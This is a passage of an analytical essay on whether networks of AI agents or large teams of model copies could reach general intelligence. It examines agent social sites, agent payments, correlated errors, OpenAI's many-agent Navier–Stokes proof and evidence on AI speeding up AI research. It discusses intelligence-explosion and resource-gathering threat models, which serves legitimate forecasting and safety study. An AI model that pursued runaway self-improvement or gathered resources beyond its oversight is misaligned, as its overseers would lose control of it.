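This was largely a result of how agents join the site. They run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. Each agent downloads the Moltbook part of its checklist from the site's server, so all of them follow the same instructions. In this respect, Moltbook was closer to many copies of one program than to a society. When the site introduced a strict rule, such as a limit on posting, behaviour changed immediately across the network. Agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until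 the site made upvoting a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist in March halved the number of posts per day.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *MoltNet*. They followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted their communities' norms and enforced those norms on others. Both findings could be right, since an agent can copy a community's style without using anything that other agents tell it. A patchwork AGI, however, would depend on agents using what others provide.

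Moltbook is not a fair test of agent markets, because its agents have nothing to gain by cooperating and keep no memory between sessions. But it is evidence against the idea that general intelligence will appear once enough agents can talk to each other.

### What agents pay for

Payments are better evidence of useful exchange than posts, since a buyer usually wants something in return. The most widely used system for agents is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A purchase works like this:

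1. An agent asks a website for some data.
2. The site replies with a price and the standard web code 402, which means "payment required".
3. The agent signs a transfer of digital dollars.
4. A third party checks the transfer and records it on a blockchain.
5. The site sends the data.

The agent can buy a single web search or image without an account or subscription. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* finds that most purchases are tools for software developers. One company, Firecrawl, charges a cent to extract data from a web page.

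This is the kind of per-use payment that Miller and Drexler predicted, and the accounting costs that once limited it have fallen a lot. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, which counted more than 138 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 by mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents, which may not cover the fee on a card payment. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

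But the amount of money is tiny. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* and Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, each added up the value of x402 payments, with different coverage:

| Count | Coverage | Payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | Base only | 11.6 million | $0.6 million | 5 cents |
| Visa | Since May 2025, with adjustments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
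| Hodge | Three blockchains, reported in September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

The largest of these totals is about 0.05% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in mid-2026.

Agents account for only part of even these sums. An x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as other transfers of its type, so *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) treats such counts as an upper bound. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also warn that an interested party can inflate the counts by creating payments at almost no cost. For example, someone with two wallets could send the same cent back and forth a million times.

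Hodge concludes that most x402 volume doesn't come from agents and that much of it isn't commerce. a16z crypto compares a reported $24 million of agent payments in 30 days with the roughly $3 million it finds in blockchain data for the same period, a figure that still includes people trading with themselves. a16z crypto invests in the industry, so it has little reason to understate the market.

On the other hand, these figures leave out most of what agents use. Companies pay for models, data and computing through ordinary accounts, and agents inside one company don't need to bill each other. The low totals show only that open trade between strangers is small. In much of that trade, agents are buying from ordinary software companies, not from other agents. ASPERN puts all payments between agents so far at about $1 million.

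In the 2025 paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and several colleagues predicted that an agent economy would form without anyone designing it and would be closely tied to the human one. So far the prediction of close ties fits well, since agents spend people's dollars on the services of human companies. The prediction that no one would design the economy fits less well, because companies are designing its payment systems. When a foundation to run x402 launched in July 2026, its 40 members included Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

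### How different are the agents?

If every agent fails at the same tasks, connecting them doesn't enable them to do those tasks. Counting agents reveals little about how much their abilities differ, because a million agents can run on a few models. Every agent in Project Deal, for example, was a version of Claude.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both gave a wrong answer, they gave the same one 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

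Similar errors make it less useful for agents to check each other's work. Suppose that two agents each miss a fault with probability p, and that the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two agents each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, and the second agent catches 40% of the faults the first one missed instead of 80%.

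The similarity extends to tasks with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Models still have different strengths. On recent tests, for example, OpenAI's models do better on some and Anthropic's on others. Agents running on the same model can also have different tools, private data and permissions. A network of agents could therefore do more than any one agent, though mainly because each has access to different things.

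Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims and so cooperate more easily. That is plausible, but a network of copies also has less of the variety that their hypothesis depends on. Even with millions of agents, such an economy could rely on three or four developers, and much of the income would go to them because every agent's owner has to pay for the model behind it.

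### Has any network become general?

A patchwork AGI would have no single system to test, so Tomašev and colleagues propose assessing the network as a whole. Their main criterion is that it routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also look for a stable core of closely connected agents and for sudden jumps in problem-solving, especially if the network is also gathering resources.

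No known network of independent agents meets the main criterion. Moltbook produced almost no joint work. The two market experiments showed that agents could trade, but not that trading gave them any new ability. The x402 payments are too hard to interpret to show a new ability either, though an agent that pays a stronger model for help is doing what the hypothesis describes.

ASPERN traces 87% of the agent payments it covers to 446 addresses that never stop paying. A stable core like this may be the easiest sign of an agent economy to find, but it is also easy to misread. The addresses could belong to the busiest members of a real economy, or to a few hundred scripts that repeat the same purchase. The payment pattern doesn't show whether the agents have learned to do anything new together.

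The hypothesis is also about how AGI *first* arrives, so it would be wrong if a single model became general before any network did, even if agents traded widely with each other. Single models currently look more likely to get there first. The best single agents already complete many freelance projects to a professional standard, while no network of independent agents has shown broad abilities that its members lack.

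Teams in which one company directs many copies of its own model come closest to meeting the criterion. They resemble the firms in Miller and Drexler's market, inside which a central plan replaces haggling. Tomašev and colleagues are less concerned about systems that developers build on purpose, because developers can test these and add safeguards.

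## What large teams of agents can do

The best-known result from a team of copies controlled by one company is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which took about 10,000 agents 88 hours.

### Ten thousand agents and one equation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any of four statements. In statements A and B, smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid, while in C and D, a flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

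OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

1. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the institute's Millennium Prize problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.
2. Staff gave different groups different statements to prove, so some groups looked for a breakdown while others tried to rule one out.
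3. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. They showed that a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction, can break down with no outside force. The Euler equations describe such fluids.
4. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and switched them to a newer version of the model.
5. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collected the most useful ideas from each group, and staff used these to prompt the groups again.
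6. On 5 September, a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof of statement C. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning it into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

People chose the problems and decided where to put the agents, and the agents did the mathematics. The announcement doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents in the winning group divided the work among themselves, but its totals give some idea. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they did most of their work between messages. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million possible pairs, or 18 for every message sent.

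OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices. At that rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

OpenAI did not report giving the same budget to a single agent, or to 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate, so the result shows that a large team can solve a very hard problem, but not how much its size contributed.

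### A rumour and a rival

The idea of using an outside force came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that most experts left the force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference. In 2025 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up the approach with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and they used Anthropic's models to explore it. By 15 August 2026 they had proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down under an outside force.

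OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about this work. The rumour was exaggerated, since the pair had not solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished proof. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before the pair released it, and that its own proofs are very different. It said that data from the pair's use of OpenAI products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

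Hanson had listed leaks among the things that shrink a lead. On OpenAI's account, this leak was only the news that famous problems were being solved, with no mathematics. By the same account, that news was enough to start a huge effort the same day. If Buckmaster is right, a usable method leaked too. Either way, OpenAI had a proof three weeks after a rival's unpublished breakthrough on a related problem.

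The mathematician Terence Tao reported that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that Navier–Stokes flows can break down with no outside force, something OpenAI's agents had not shown.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of another famous conjecture on the same day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. Both companies proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, and Anthropic's proof gave a slightly stronger bound. The shared date fits the small leads in the public rankings, but it doesn't show that the companies found their proofs at the same time, because OpenAI, which published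 second, could have finished its proof earlier.

### Results from a single prompt

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them, with far less organisation than the Navier–Stokes effort.

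One of the manuscripts proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical optimisation problems, it is very hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the standard methods give. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years and found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. She described a "completely new bizarre code" at its centre. Lean had checked this proof and some of the others, but Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone yet understood any of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

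Results like these can be very cheap. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results from an internal version of the model. The tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000, or $200 per result. At the prices above, Navier–Stokes cost more than 30,000 times as much, but it was also a much harder problem, so the difference in cost is weak evidence of how efficient the team was.

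More than one agent may do the work requested in a single prompt. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) says he wrongly expected that people would need to design agent teams carefully, much as they build companies. Recent models can organise the work themselves.

The Aaronson-Ambainis proof shows that a company can make a discovery using another company's model. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had asked whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data while reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture that rules this out. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its research system ran several copies of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. The system later improved the result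 twice.

The proof builds on earlier human work, and four Stanford researchers had settled a special case in August. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that most experts had never believed in the speedups the proof rules out. Still, a small company solved a long-open problem with a model it didn't own and the public couldn't use. Rented capabilities would spread this way in Hanson's economy too, but here Anthropic decides who gets the model.

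### Teams on an equal budget

Controlled experiments show more clearly what a team adds. In 2025 Anthropic described the research feature of its Claude product, in which a lead agent plans a search and hands parts of it to other agents. On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that running three to five agents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

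Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* reports that the team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In a separate web-search test, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in scores, so much of the team's advantage may have come from using more tokens. According to the Slashdot article, Anthropic also thought coding was less suited to this approach.

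Tran and Kiela tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). They gave single agents and teams the same budget of "thinking" tokens for questions that take several steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got these scores:

| Thinking budget in tokens | One agent | Several agents in sequence |
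|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3% | 46.2% |
| 500 | 48.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 50.7% |
| 2,000 | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| 5,000 | 54.5% | 52.4% |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 51.6% |

The team's large advantage at 100 tokens is probably misleading. The budget covered only hidden reasoning, and the team wrote an average of 527 visible words to the single agent's 138, so it may have done more of its thinking in text that didn't count toward the budget. *PACE* (2026) reports the same pattern for teams whose members debate. They led by about 8 percentage points at 100 tokens, when reasoning was cut short, and trailed by 2 to 4 points from 1,000 tokens upward.

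Extra computing power doesn't always make a team better than a single agent. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a planner passed work to an executor and then to a third agent. The team only tied with a single agent, at 73.9%, even with two to three times as much computing power. In *An Exact Generate* (2026), letting one small model reason for longer raised its score by about 9 points and its token use from 528 to 1,995 per question. Teams of 30 small models could match that only when the researchers picked the best team design for each test afterwards, and those teams used 13.5 times as many tokens.

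One cause of these poor returns is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between agents' errors is ρ, a standard formula says that averaging the estimates of n agents is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 30 agents are worth 1.9 independent agents, and no number of agents is worth more than 2. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes its name from the finding that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard. On a hard test of general knowledge, 30 debating copies of a small model were worth about 1.1 independent agents. Their accuracy was 57.9%, up from 55.5% for one. Debate is also expensive, because each agent reads what all the others wrote. With 30 agents, that makes 870 readings per round.

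### Work that splits and work that doesn't

Dividing a job among agents is different from having them all answer the same question. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tools, instructions and computing power were the same across 260 combinations of model, team and task.

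Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* found that a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent on financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a company's accounts at once. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each action changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Agents working independently multiplied errors about 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold under a coordinator. Teams helped least when a single agent was already good at the task.

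Amdahl's law, from the design of parallel computers, gives the greatest possible speedup from dividing a job. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on n agents, the job goes faster by at most a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

| Share of the work that can run in parallel | Limit with 5 agents | Limit with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2 times |
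| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

The experiments in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) broadly fit this law. Teams wrote code libraries, analysed data and drew pictures. They generally gained more speed when fewer steps had to wait for earlier ones, though the gain also depended on the model.

When a team of 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler for Anthropic, the work became harder to divide as the project went on. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, Anthropic found dividing it trivial, since each agent could choose a different test. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. The solution was to let an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part of the kernel.

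Teams of agents can also divide up the search for security flaws effectively. In an Anthropic experiment, a team of coordinated agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate over a long run. The agents reviewed each other's reports, and another agent rejected duplicates and errors. Anthropic compared this team with agents working separately, but told the separate agents to look only in certain places, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of coordination.

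For most projects, the best team size is probably far below 10,000 agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), going from one agent to seven raised the average score from 77.1 to 78.2 but used 6.4 times as many tokens.

### Faster or more intelligent?

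In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued from experiments of this kind that more agents mainly add speed. A larger team can solve many problems sooner, but adding agents soon does little to help it solve harder ones. Naam therefore doubted that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often assume much larger gains from running more copies. He accepted that the evidence was thin and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the answer.

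The philosopher Toby Ord had reached a less reassuring conclusion two weeks earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes his estimate that ten times as many agents achieve as much as one agent given three to five times as many tokens. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, but could finish in half the time. Ord had hoped that the gains would be smaller, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. (Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

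If Ord's estimate held for very large teams, the gains would multiply with each tenfold increase:

| Agents | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 times |
| 100 | 9 to 25 times |
| 10,000 | 81 to 625 times |

On these figures, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would achieve as much as one agent working for ten months to six years. This is a large extrapolation, and it assumes that one agent could keep making progress for years. But it shows why speed and intelligence are hard to separate in practice. In a race, a team that solves a problem in four days has an ability that a rival needing six years lacks, even if the rival's agent is just as clever.

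Mathematics may also suit large teams better than most of the tasks in the experiments. A proof is much easier to check than to find, so the team needs only one success. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of working, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 are almost certain to produce one. Extra attempts are wasted if all the copies overlook the same idea, which is a good reason to send groups in different directions, as OpenAI did.

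The mathematics results are consistent with Naam's claim that a team gains speed, since one agent making all the attempts in turn would eventually succeed too. OpenAI also switched to a better model during the Navier–Stokes effort, and most of the October results needed only one prompt, so a stronger model may have mattered more than the number of agents. The editor who republished Naam's essay similarly doubted how much the limits of teams matter while models keep improving.

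However, Naam's evidence may understate what future teams can do. Many of the experiments used small or older models and relied on instructions to make them cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would instead train agents for teamwork. Such training could reduce duplicated work, but it can't remove the need to do some steps in order.

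### One owner, thousands of copies

In some ways, the Navier–Stokes team resembles the local scenario from the 2008 debate. It had one owner and a secret model, and within days it used its own result on the Euler equations to work on a harder problem. Unlike Engelbart's laboratory, OpenAI could run thousands of mathematical agents itself, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI could do much of a community's intellectual work. But the agents also drew on centuries of published mathematics, and solving Navier–Stokes didn't make them better at designing AI.

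Like the services in Drexler's 2019 model, the team had a defined task and stopped when it was done. But the team consisted of general agents with different instructions rather than specialised services, which is closer to the "open agencies" he described in 2023. The team's success partly answers Ngo's doubt that complex work can be divided, though the Minecraft results show that some of it still can't be.

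A large team of copies is neither one powerful mind nor many different ones, the two possibilities that the debate in 2008 and 2019 was mostly about. Every member of this team had much the same abilities, so it isn't a patchwork AGI or the varied population of specialised AIs that Yudkowsky had said should not outperform people.

Copying agents favours companies with a lot of computing power, because each copy needs chips to run on. But if Ord is right, a company that can run ten times as many agents as a rival gets only three to five times the benefit. A better model that it keeps to itself could be a bigger advantage.

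## AI that does AI research: how strong the loop is and where it runs

A private model gives a company its biggest advantage if it can help build the next model. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Drexler all expected AI to improve AI, but they disagreed about how strong the feedback would be and whether it would run inside one system, inside one company or across a whole economy. The leading developers now use AI for enough of their research to provide some evidence on both points.

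### When automated research speeds itself up

Forecasters often describe the strength of the feedback with a returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and cumulative effort is all the research ever done to improve it. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, so the same chips do four times as much work.

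Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Each time efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling also takes more research than the last. If r is 1 and the field has done 100 units of research so far, the next doubling takes another 100 units, the one after that 200, and the one after that 400. Twice as many researchers have twice as much to do, so every doubling takes equally long. For any value of r, each doubling takes

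2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. The top of the fraction is the growth in the work needed, and the bottom is the growth in the workforce. As with Yudkowsky's k, the threshold is 1. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17 months | 57 months | 25 years |
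| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

The starting speed matters as much as r. If full automation made research so fast that AI's efficiency first doubled in a month, ten doublings would take about six months with an r of 1.2 and about two years with an r of 0.8. An r below 1 rules out a runaway explosion, but AI could still become a thousand times more efficient before progress faded.

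Nobody knows r precisely. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) developed methods to estimate it from the history of particular kinds of software. The results include about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, both with wide margins of error. For AI as a whole, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. It gave about a 60% chance that fully automated research would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

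### Experiments need chips too

The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. In practice they also have to run experiments, and these use the same scarce chips as everything else. One simple way to include this is

research effort = (AI labour)^α × (computing power for experiments)^(1 − α),

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the labour matters. If α is 0.5 and the computing power is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 41%. With an r of 1.2, each doubling in efficiency then takes 26% longer than the last, and the loop fades. To keep speeding up, it would need α × r to be above 1, which here means an r above 2.

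The formula may still overstate the loop's strength, because it lets labour replace experiments without limit. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI developers combined researchers and computing power between 2014 and 2024. The two could easily replace each other in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The same data therefore fit both a loop that keeps accelerating and one that soon stalls for lack of chips.

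Better judgement could get around part of this limit, because a researcher who picks the right experiment the first time needs fewer chips than one who tries ten. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran them, so differences in programming ability didn't affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as those best attempts, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

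Models do much worse when they have to judge research and have no score to improve. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to choose the better one in each pair. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers about 77% of the time. The best model matched those answers 60% of the time in August 2026. In a November rerun, two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it. AI may therefore be better at reaching a given research goal than at choosing one.

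### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI has published the most detail about its own use of AI, releasing a first set of figures in early September 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, at the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

OpenAI published a second set of figures in November, in *Research acceleration* (2026). When researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents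 ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest bills at $23,000 a day.

Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these percentages are hard to compare over time. If they give agents harder work as the agents improve, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress. If researchers keep the hardest parts for themselves, the October figure overstates how much of the whole job AI can do.

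Agents are also much less reliable at this work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time in METR's results with the same measure inside OpenAI and Google. Extending METR's results to the best model of 1 September gave 26.7 hours, which Naam calculated was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal figures are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Agents fail at one in five jobs that would take a researcher 12 minutes, yet finish nearly half of those that would take several hours. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and an agent can fail at a short one because it misunderstands what the researcher wants. Some tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses in a reply to critics.

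Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

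In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true. If progress gets harder every year, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. The October finding suggests that any such help had not yet been large enough to lift progress above the existing trend.

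### Two years of progress in one at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study, provides the strongest evidence of a speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a version of Epoch AI's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

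METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

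The result is fragile, however. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. METR also thought other causes had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws attention to the timing, two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a story about rapidly accelerating AI was useful to the company. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny, and it disagreed with the company in public on a related matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's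 Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have models of roughly similar ability, so a near-doubling at Anthropic should have some counterpart at OpenAI. By Grendel1209's reading of the charts, OpenAI's use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

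Lines of code are a poor measure of research. Amdahl's law applies here too. As a reader of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa pointed out, if coding is half of the job, even instant coding can at most double a researcher's output. An eightfold rise in code is far more than that, so either the rest of the job has also become much faster or much of the new code adds little to the research. The flat count of experiments makes the second explanation more likely.

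A sudden improvement can also have ordinary causes. On 24 November METR published an analysis of OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text, which showed a jump in about March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, and that when it succeeded, the gains from two years of human research and a lot of spare computing power arrived all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this simple explanation is right, but considers it the default until there is a better one.

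### Is the loop strong enough?

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) makes the most detailed case against an imminent explosion. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep itself going, even if AI did all the research. On a scale where 1 is the threshold, his estimate puts the loop between 0.1 and 0.2, about as weak as Yudkowsky's self-optimising compiler.

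His most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's September figures. The company's researchers were each using 124 times as many tokens as before, but they ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. A 124-fold increase is about seven doublings, so each doubling in AI use came with only about 7% more experiments. If experiments are a fair measure of research effort and r is 1.2, a rough calculation gives about 0.12 doublings in efficiency for each doubling in AI use, which is within Naam's range.

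The main weakness of the calculation is that it treats all experiments as equal. The number of experiments depends on how many chips a researcher gets, so it could stay flat even if AI made each experiment much more useful. Counting experiments would therefore miss efficiency gains like those in *TasteVal*. Token use is also a loose measure of AI labour, since people use more tokens as they get cheaper and agents waste some of them. Naam calls his estimate tentative and says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

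In September, Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, which came out six weeks later, doesn't refute him, because a loop well below the threshold can still speed up research. At a strength of 0.2, each improvement leads to further improvements that together add a quarter to the original gain. Only a speed-up that keeps growing without matching growth in chips and spending would refute him, and a year of data from one company can't show that.

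In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) takes a position similar to Naam's. He expects AI to make research much easier and to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed sides in November 2026. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In that month's essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel predicted AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. A reader who used AI at work every day objected that they saw nothing like this, and Patel conceded a good deal in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Patel had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how productive they are. Patel thinks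 it is naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can do all office work.

The comparison with mathematics is reasonable but incomplete. AI went from Olympiad problems to famous open ones in about a year, which many experts did not expect. But mathematicians can check a proof by computer at little cost, while testing an idea for training a better model may take a long and expensive experiment. Small-scale results can also be misleading, as they were for the Transformer.

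Ege Erdil, who helped produce the early estimates of r, expects a longer wait. The forecasts below are all from late 2026, but they are on somewhat different questions.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
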